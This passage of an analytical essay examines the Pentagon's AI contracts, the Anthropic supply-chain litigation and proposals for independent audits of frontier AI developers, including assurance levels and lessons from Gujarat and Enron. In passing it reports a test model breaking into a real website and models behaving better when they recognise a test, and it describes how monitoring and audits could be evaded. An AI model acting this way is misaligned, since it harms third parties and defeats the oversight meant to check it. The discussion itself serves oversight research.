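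The contract allows the Pentagon to use the system for all lawful purposes consistent with, among other things, "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI could argue that its safety stack is one of these protocols, which would let the company refuse a lawful request without breaking the agreement. But the phrase does not specify whose protocols count, and the Pentagon could reply that it has many of its own. None of the published clauses mentions the safety stack.

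Hegseth's memo supports the Pentagon's side. Tillipman reads the memo's demand for models "free from usage policy constraints" as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms, because a model that refuses a lawful order on its maker's instructions is the kind of tool Hegseth wanted to avoid. The request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" in the disputed contract document fits this reading, although OpenAI says it rejected that wording.

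Altman's remarks to employees suggest that OpenAI's position depends partly on the government's goodwill. He said he hoped OpenAI would have the best models, which would encourage the government to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also predicted that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. Tillipman concludes that the government tolerates the safeguards but is not bound by them. That may go too far, since the unpublished part of the contract could bind the government. But whatever its contractual rights, a company that expects to lose business to a more compliant competitor has a reason to loosen its filters.

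OpenAI says the Pentagon plans a working group of AI developers, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. The group could settle some of these questions in advance, such as how to handle a blocked request in an emergency. But OpenAI describes it as a forum for dialogue and does not say it can decide disputes.

### The supply-chain cases

The litigation concerns what the government may do to a company that insists on limits to how its products are used. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and each designation was challenged in a different court. The courts have not ruled on whether the Pentagon ever broke a supplier's limits.

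The older law is section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces, which Congress first passed in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military systems through a global technology industry. It defines the risk as the possibility that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to review decisions under the 2018 law.

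#### The ruling against the first designation

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the first designation was arbitrary and broke the procurement law. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand. She also held that Hegseth had exceeded his authority by barring military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

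Lin's reasoning on speech relied on what officials had written at the time. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". In a four-page memo containing the government's entire rationale, Michael wrote that the risk had increased when the company acted in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin did not believe this. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about their draft contract, which suggests he did not suspect the company of sabotage.

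Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her final order permanently blocks the challenged measures but leaves the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. The ruling protects a supplier from wider punishment for refusing a contract term, but it does not entitle the supplier to a contract that includes its limits.

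Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, argues the government's case but agrees with Lin that the words "national security" should not end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he objects that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it does not explain why a contractor with no military use for Claude should also have to stop buying it.

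A week after the ruling, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official still stood by the blacklist, but that the administration was not entirely united on the company.

#### The ruling for the second designation

The D.C. Circuit had been more cautious from the start, refusing in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's access to AI during a war, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

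On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Katsas did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the definition depends on what the company does, whatever its reasons.

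Anthropic argued that it has no back door into Claude and no way to switch it off. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber". This argument has some force, particularly since Hegseth wants new models within 30 days. But every AI developer shapes its models in training, and in Lin's case the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from other developers in having openly refused a contract term.

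The majority rejected Anthropic's free speech claim. It agreed that the company's advocacy on AI safety is protected, but held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential. Lin had reviewed largely the same events and concluded that the speech itself was a substantial motive. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the older law's narrower definition, but said her decision did not control a case under the newer law.

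The majority also did not require Hegseth to try milder measures first, such as examining each use of Claude by each major contractor, and accepted that he could make "a clean break". The majority held that any failure to warn Anthropic in advance was harmless because the company later received the Pentagon's evidence, responded to it, and lost its request for reconsideration in June.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" among terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she concluded that it means deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or "risk being designated a national security threat".

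Her warning applies directly to OpenAI. A classifier that blocks a lawful request denies the Pentagon part of the product's function, and under the majority's reading OpenAI's good intentions would make no difference. A designation would be harder to justify because the Pentagon knowingly accepted OpenAI's arrangement. But if they later disagreed about a filter, OpenAI would have to weigh enforcing its red line against the risk of exclusion. Google's reported terms largely avoid this risk because they leave Google little to enforce.

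#### After the rulings

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the majority had given Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's. The Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

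In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing. He notes that the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though so small a sample doesn't guarantee the outcome of this case. If the full court adopted Henderson's view, a supplier that openly insisted on its limits could still lose the contract, but the Pentagon could not use the 2018 law to label it a security risk for doing so.

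## What would an independent audit of an AI company examine?

In the Pentagon deals, the supplier and the customer check each other, and everyone else has to rely on what they report. An independent audit would bring in an examiner whom neither controls.

Brundage and colleagues published a detailed plan for such audits in January 2026. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The evaluation can also cover matters on which the company has made no claims. Both parts require "deep, secure access to non-public information", which scorecards compiled from published documents lack.

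The authors are well informed, but they also have an interest in the plan's success. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, co-founded a non-profit called AVERI to make these audits "effective and universal", as he writes in *The Launch of AVERI*. Several co-authors work for groups that already assess developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would have more work if the plan succeeded.

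The plan covers developers that keep their model weights private. It leaves out companies that only build other firms' models into products, as Palantir does with Claude in Maven. Under the plan, high-risk uses would still need separate assessments of how a system behaves in the setting where it is used.

### Four categories of risk

Auditors would concentrate on harms that follow directly from what a developer does or fails to do. Brundage and colleagues list four categories:

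- *intentional misuse*, such as cyberattacks, fraud or work on biological weapons
- *unintended system behaviour*, such as a model permanently deleting important files
- *information security*, such as theft of model weights or customers' data
- *emergent social phenomena*, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

This list covered all of the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents, except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did not cause very significant harm. That is somewhat reassuring, but the database contains only reported incidents, and few reports are likely to come from classified networks.

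Some military risks fit the list better than others. If a model misread an image and put a school on a target list, that would be unintended behaviour. Mass surveillance by a government customer is harder to place, because the paper describes misuse as the work of "malicious actors", and an intelligence office whose lawyers had approved its request would not see itself as one. However, the paper also proposes that auditors compare a company's conduct with its own stated safety and security policies, so an auditor could examine a red line if the terms of the audit included it.

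### Why examine the whole company?

An auditor who assesses one system correctly can still be badly wrong about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error.

A developer runs many models at once, including cheaper versions, previews for partners, research models that no customer sees, and copies adapted for a single government agency. The riskiest may not be on sale. An auditor could have approved every product OpenAI sold without learning of the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development.

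Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when other software breaks the job into many small steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk from a badly behaved model low. A company may also protect its public service well but leave its stored model weights exposed, so a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards.

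The paper recommends that auditors examine a company's models and software, its computing hardware and its governance together. Records of hardware use matter because a large, unexplained block of computing time may mean that the company has trained or run a model it hasn't mentioned. An auditor who understands how the company makes decisions can better judge how far to trust its documents. For instance, a test report deserves less trust if its author needed a good result to meet a launch date.

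### The four AI Assurance Levels

Some audits justify much more confidence than others. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how sure the auditor is of the findings, so an audit could in principle have a high level and still find that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Access | Time | What the auditor takes on the company's word | Conclusion it justifies |
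|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with its classifiers on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | Weeks to a few months | Most statements about training, procedures and systems outside the audit | The auditor found no glaring problems in this system |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to the inner workings of key systems; sample logs; records of decisions and computing power; interviews across departments | Months at least | That the areas sampled are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | The company did what it said in the areas examined |
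| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision; automated monitoring | Several years | Very little, though the auditor assumes that the monitoring works | The claim is very likely true of the whole company |
| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, with tamper-evident records, checks on the chips and unannounced inspections by several teams | Continuous | Almost nothing | The claim holds even if the company has tried hard to cheat |

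The biggest difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at the two lower levels can find mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch a company determined to deceive them.

For now, the paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-1 is a modest standard, which Fortune (2026) likened to the outside testing that AI companies already arrange. The paper estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, while AAL-2 might cost $1 million or more. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. Even that would be a small sum for a leading developer, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

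In January, "Frontier AI Auditing" rated AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. One reason is that auditors at these levels must be confident they have seen everything that matters. An employee can disable a safety feature with a small change or carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and it is hard to prove that nobody has. Researchers are working on ways to account for all of a company's computing power and to prove how it trained a model, but these methods are not ready for the largest systems.

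The auditor would also need to notice such changes as they happen, which requires monitoring tools that developers and auditors have yet to build. The evidence that would best convince a sceptic is often what a company most needs to protect, a problem familiar from arms control. The paper offers a guess that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

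### Testing one claim at each level

Suppose a developer says, "Our safety classifiers run on every deployment." The auditor would first have to get the company to define its terms. "Run" could mean that the classifiers block dangerous requests or only that they score each request. "Every deployment" might not include tools for the company's own staff, previews for partners, or copies that customers run on their own machines.

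In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor would ask for a list of deployments and a signed statement that the list was complete, and would then test one deployment. The auditor could send requests that the classifiers should block, with the classifiers on and then off, and compare the answers. This would be good evidence about that deployment, but the rest of the claim would still depend on the signed statement. The manager who signed it might not know that a colleague had switched the classifiers off for a large customer.

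An AAL-2 auditor would ask for samples of logs, release checklists and records of any exceptions that managers had approved. For each deployment in the sample, the auditor could check whether the number of requests matched the number of classifier results. Interviews with engineers might reveal exceptions that nobody had written down.

But sampling is a weak way to verify a claim about *every* deployment. Suppose that a company has 200 deployments, and that 4 of them lack the classifiers. The chance that an auditor who checks 20 at random will miss all 4 is

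(180 × 179 × 178 × 177) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197),

or about 65%. The auditor would have to check 105 of them to bring the chance below 5%. An experienced auditor would do better by starting with the deployments most likely to be exceptions, such as versions for government agencies. Even so, no sample can include a deployment that is missing from the company's list.

AAL-3 deals with much of that problem. The auditor would have continuous access to the company's systems and would get an alert whenever a deployment ran without its classifiers. The auditor could also find a large unlisted deployment by comparing the computing power in use with the company's list of deployments. The auditor might still miss a small deployment, or one hidden by someone who had tampered with the monitoring. This comparison would not reveal a copy of the model on a customer's own machines, because it would use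 none of the developer's computing power.

At AAL-4, the auditor would ask for logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and for proof generated by the chips of what software they run. Several teams would make surprise inspections, and employees could earn a reward for reporting a hidden system. The company could then deceive the auditors only by using a method the designers of these checks had not imagined, or by exploiting an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

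Even if an auditor verifies at AAL-4 that classifiers run on every deployment, the classifiers might still miss most dangerous requests. The auditor should therefore also test how many they catch, which is possible at AAL-1, at least for a single system.

### How can auditors see secrets safely?

Companies already show sensitive information to outsiders, including financial auditors and possible buyers, and Brundage and colleagues want AI audits to use similar methods. An auditor might work in the company's offices, on a device the company supplies and monitors, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Different members of the audit team could see different parts of the evidence, so that no single person could leak all of it.

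The auditor's tests also need protection from the company. If the company can see the questions, it can train a model to pass them. The paper therefore recommends test environments in which the company can neither watch nor influence the tests, and a promise from the company not to train on the questions without the auditor's consent.

The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report. The public would get a redacted version or a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary was fair. Arbitrators could settle disputes about what to redact. If a company refused access without an adequate reason, the auditor would draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

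Automated analysis might let auditors learn from records that a company is unwilling to show them. An AI model could read internal messages on the company's own servers and report whether staff had raised concerns about a release, without revealing technical secrets. The auditor would have to trust the model and whoever set it up, so it would be sensible to compare a random sample of its summaries with the originals.

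A company can also use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about private data without revealing the data. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tested a related system with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The system used protected areas of computer chips to keep both the model and the test questions secret, but it was tested only on small models that were not in commercial use.

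### Why findings expire

An audit finding can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because the developer can change the model's instructions, relax a filter, connect a new tool or send some requests to a different model.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding to lapse when one of them no longer holds. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Auditors would rely on automated monitoring for things that change constantly, such as filter settings. Similarly, in aviation, an organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to have its approval amended.

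There is no consensus yet on which changes are big enough to matter. For classifiers that a company updates often, as OpenAI does, an auditor could instead examine how the company tests and approves each update. A finding about that process would stay valid longer, but it would be weaker evidence about the classifier in use on any given day.

### What changes when the deployment is classified?

In describing the four levels, Brundage and colleagues mention security clearances only for AAL-4. An auditor of a classified deployment would need one even for the simplest check. An American firm needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it for a facility clearance. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months, far longer than an AAL-1 audit. These rules would exclude many of the small groups that now assess developers, and most foreign experts, unless the Pentagon wanted them involved.

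The customer may also hold the evidence, as the Pentagon does with the monitor in the national security version of Claude. Anthropic could truthfully say that its classifiers run on every deployment only if that monitor, which just scores requests, counts as a classifier. An auditor with complete access to Anthropic could confirm that the monitor was in the version Anthropic delivered, but only the Pentagon could show whether it was still running. So an audit that reached AAL-3 for the rest of the company would support little more than AAL-1 confidence about this deployment.

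OpenAI's arrangement should be easier to audit, because the company says it runs the safeguards itself in the cloud. An auditor with a security clearance could compare OpenAI's logs with its classifier results and plant test requests that its red lines forbid. The audit would still require the Pentagon's consent and, for ambiguous requests, an explanation from the office that sent them.

Publication is probably the hardest problem. The auditor ordinarily gives the full report to the company's board, but some board members may lack security clearance. The government decides what is classified, so if the auditor found that the Pentagon had crossed a red line, the Pentagon could have a say in whether anyone heard about it. Publishing even a good result might reveal something about how the armed forces use the model.

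The auditor, the supplier and the Pentagon could partly solve this by agreeing in advance to publish a short statement on a fixed date, whatever the result. It could give the period covered, the assurance level and a yes or no answer on each red line. If the statement didn't appear on time, people would have reason to worry. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for data centres, where a one-way device could continuously release a small amount of information whose content both sides had negotiated beforehand. Nobody has shown that an armed force would accept such an arrangement for its intelligence work.

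The paper also recommends that governments require audits before they buy AI for high-stakes uses such as defence. The Pentagon would learn more about its suppliers, but the audit would not check the Pentagon's own conduct unless it continued after the purchase and covered how the AI was used. The requirement would also conflict with Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, since an AAL-2 audit takes months.

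### Who checks developers in late 2026?

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators could do little more than query a model as any customer would. Government institutes in Britain and the United States had tested some models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

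Access has improved considerably since then. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write out before answering, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR also stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets readers judge how much the redactions matter without seeing the redacted material.

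In September, frontier AI companies promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). In October, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to internal systems (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026). The same month, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026), and OpenAI widened that monitoring.

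On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce will study how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. It published its terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

- Its staff get six weeks of access, from early December, to a handful of models, selected internal tests, and many transcripts from earlier training and testing.
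- OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.
- Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information.
- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

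Transluce discloses these restrictions and writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The most serious restriction is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. If Transluce found a danger in such a model, OpenAI's board committee would learn of it from the full report, but the public would not.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, in which six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Apollo can publicly describe the limits on its work, a right it considers essential and seems to have used already. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to tell whether models can act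 against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilots appear much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners and noted that the program was voluntary, but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment. His conclusion seems right so far. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up with broader and deeper access in early 2027, which would be a good opportunity to meet the commitment.

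Judged by the four levels, Transluce's pilot offers some of the access AAL-2 requires, but its length and narrow scope are closer to AAL-1. METR's work at Anthropic could go further if METR's staff can see what ordinary employees see and stay long enough. Brundage and colleagues suggest resident auditors of this kind as one way to achieve the continuous monitoring AAL-3 needs, and note that American regulators use them for nuclear plants and the most important banks.

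In all these arrangements, however, the developer invites the evaluator and can set the limits. METR planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and when its data proved too limited, it twice depended on OpenAI to invite it back. Neither Transluce's plan nor the four areas Apollo will study cover what military customers do with OpenAI's models.

### Leaks, delays and box-ticking

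Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. Because the same few groups assess several developers, an auditor who sees how one company trains its models could carry valuable ideas to a competitor, even unintentionally. Brundage and colleagues reply that other industries manage this risk with vetting, contracts and controlled access. The pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI are testing those methods on frontier models, but it is too early to know how well they work. The cryptographic methods, which might reassure the most cautious companies, have not been tested on models that large.

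Outside testing can also cause harm directly. OpenAI has disclosed that, in a third-party cybersecurity test, a configuration mistake connected its models to the internet, and one of them broke into a real website whose address happened to match the fictional target's. Developers have made the same kind of mistake in their own tests, so this is a reason to hold evaluators to strict security standards, not to exclude them.

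The second worry is that audits will delay releases. The paper proposes matching the depth of an audit to the risk, and examining slow-changing matters on a regular schedule so that each release needs only a shorter review. It also argues that audits could speed up adoption, because customers could rely on a shared assessment instead of each doing their own. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it yet in frontier AI. Nobody has tried running AAL-2 audits on every major release of a leading developer. If a release does not wait for the audit, people will be using the model before the auditor reports.

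Some delay would be worthwhile, because an audit that could never hold up a release would do little to stop a dangerous one. The burden would fall unfairly on careful companies if only they took part, so Brundage and colleagues want all frontier developers to be audited, whether or not the law requires it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry association, is more cautious. It supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and stresses that they cannot replace a company's internal safety processes, and Brundage and colleagues agree that they cannot.

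The objection that audits turn into box-ticking is the hardest to answer, because this has happened elsewhere. The paper acknowledges that financial auditors still sometimes follow procedures and miss large problems, even after the reforms that followed the Enron scandal. It proposes letting AI auditors choose their own methods, change the scope when they find something suspicious, and try to break safeguards. OpenAI has advised that evaluation reports should state which claim a test was meant to examine, which makes it harder to present an easy test as proof of safety.

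The paper also calls for a new body to accredit auditors, inspect their work and punish bad practice. No such body exists for frontier AI, and it would have to compete with AI companies for scarce experts. In the meantime, a fairly simple way to test the quality of an audit is to give a second auditor the same access and see whether they reach the same conclusion. The paper proposes this kind of check, and the companies that now host several evaluators at once could easily pay to try it.

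## Can an auditor be independent of the company that hires it?

An auditor with excellent access may still write a lenient report if the client would drop it over a harsh one. Several industries have faced this problem for decades, and researchers have tested at least one reform in a proper experiment.

### When does it pay to shade a report?

A short model with invented numbers shows how the incentive works. Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault in a company's safeguards and has to decide whether to play it down. Let *q* be the chance that an honest report loses the client, *V* the future profit from that client, *c* the chance that someone exposes a shaded report, and *F* the cost to the auditor if they do. An auditor who cared only about money would shade the report whenever

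*qV* > *cF*.

Suppose an honest report has a 40% chance of losing the auditor a client worth $2 million, an expected loss of $800,000. Suppose also that a report slanted in the client's favor has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor $5 million in fines and lost business, an expected loss of $250,000. The auditor would then be $550,000 better off slanting the report. The table shows how each of four reforms alone would change these figures.

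| Reform | What changes | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of shading | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $800,000 | $250,000 | Shading |
| Someone other than the company picks the auditor | *q* falls to 5% | $100,000 | $250,000 | Honesty |
| The auditor may not sell the client other services | *V* falls to $1 million | $400,000 | $250,000 | Shading |
| A second team repeats a random sample of the work | *c* rises to 20% | $800,000 | $1,000,000 | Honesty |
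| Regulators double the penalty | *F* rises to $10 million | $800,000 | $500,000 | Shading |

Combining the two reforms that fail on their own would work, at $400,000 against $500,000. The table omits paying auditors from a common fund because that would change little by itself. If the company could still choose and dismiss its auditor, the auditor would still have to keep the company happy to receive the next payment.

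Real auditors also care about honesty, and many would report the fault whatever the consequences for them. But some bias is unconscious, and larger fines do little to reduce it.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they choose and pay. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Despite these rules, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that everyone involved considered the audits unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

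Working with the state regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 plants in two industrial regions that fell under the audit rule. They picked about half of the plants at random for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
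3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely showed a reading within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Misreporting was worse for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. According to Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit when 59% did.

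The new system cut false passes by 80%, to roughly 6% of audits. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them and would now learn which plants they were.

Differences in honesty between auditors do not easily explain these results. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully at plants that had not chosen them.

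The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because the treated plants got all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Higher pay without back-checks would leave auditors free to take money on the side, and back-checks alone would not stop plants from seeking out an auditor with a reputation for leniency. The old safeguards, a limit on repeat business and a penalty that the regulator seldom had the evidence to use, had not been enough.

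### What carries over to AI?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, but AI auditing has the same conflict of interest and allows one of the same evasions. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, which gave plants time to switch on their pollution controls for the day. An AI model that recognises a test can likewise behave better than usual, so an unannounced check is more informative in both cases.

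Random assignment would be much harder. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, but only about a dozen companies have published frontier safety frameworks, and only a handful of groups have the skill to assess them. If four evaluators rotate among six developers, each evaluator knows it will soon return to the company it has just criticised. Developers would also object, with some reason, to giving their most valuable secrets to a randomly chosen group. A workable compromise might let a regulator choose from a short list of evaluators that the company has already cleared on security grounds.

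Back-checks would also be harder to use on AI models than on chimneys. Two laboratories that measure sulphur dioxide in the same chimney should get similar answers, so the researchers could pay auditors by how closely the readings matched, but nobody has an agreed measure of whether a model would deceive its developer. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, notes open questions about the state of the science as well as the evaluators' independence. Even reading the evidence is difficult. According to Gioino, Alan Chan of GovAI called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records in the Hugging Face case "super, super unreliable". Two honest teams might therefore disagree, and a bonus for agreement could just teach evaluators to copy one another.

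Some claims about AI, however, are as easy to verify as pollution readings. A second team could check whether a monitor was running during a random sample of the model's tasks, or whether the company fixed a flaw by the date it gave. It would make sense to start back-checks with these claims.

Gujarat's plants also faced a regulator that could fine them, close them or have their electricity cut off. Accurate audits reduced pollution because plants expected the regulator to act on bad results. A frontier AI developer that volunteers for an evaluation may face only embarrassment if the result is bad.

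### Financial auditing after Enron

Financial auditing resembles AI auditing more closely in some ways, because a few large firms dominate it and much of the work requires judgement. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. That was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron mattered far more to the Houston office that handled it. The partner in charge of an account may therefore depend on a client that the firm as a whole could lose without serious harm.

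In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created an oversight board to authorize, inspect and fine the auditors of listed companies. The act stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also had a committee of independent directors hire the auditor, instead of the managers whose accounts are being examined, and required members of an audit team to wait a year before taking a top financial post at the client.

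The company being audited still selects and pays the auditor. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed. The researchers wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

The oversight board's inspections suggest that the weaker reforms had limited success. In 2023 its inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed, and in 2024 they found this in 39%. Inspectors choose many of these audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a poorly supported opinion may still be correct. Still, these rates are high for a profession that has been supervised for two decades. The public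 knows about them because someone other than the client reviews the auditors' work, which nobody routinely does for audits of AI developers.

### Self-regulation without sanctions

An industry can also try to police itself. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, the whole chemical industry's reputation suffered. By 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed the industry favourably, down from 30% a decade earlier. In 1989 its American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme with ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. All of the association's members, about 180 companies, had to adopt it.

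In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox explain how little the codes demanded. The codes required companies to have certain procedures, but not to achieve particular results. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by replacing a toxic solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the assessment, but nobody outside the company had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

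The programme's supporters reasonably expected that executives would feel embarrassed in front of their peers, staff would absorb new values, and companies would learn good methods from one another. The danger was that a poor performer could join for the badge, change nothing, and become harder to distinguish from companies that were trying to improve. King and Lenox used the government's register of toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies, and found that the members improved more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit penalties.

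The programme may still have done some good, since Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that it made accidents at members' plants less likely. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, whereas a slow release of pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If the same pattern holds in AI, voluntary codes should work better against the theft of a company's models, which would hurt the company directly, than against harms to people who are not its customers.

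The industry later added outside checks. Its representative responded to the research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), pointing out that the industry had replaced the old codes and created a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance and rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. The 2023 White House AI commitments had neither feature and resemble Responsible Care in its first decade.

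### New York's audits of hiring software

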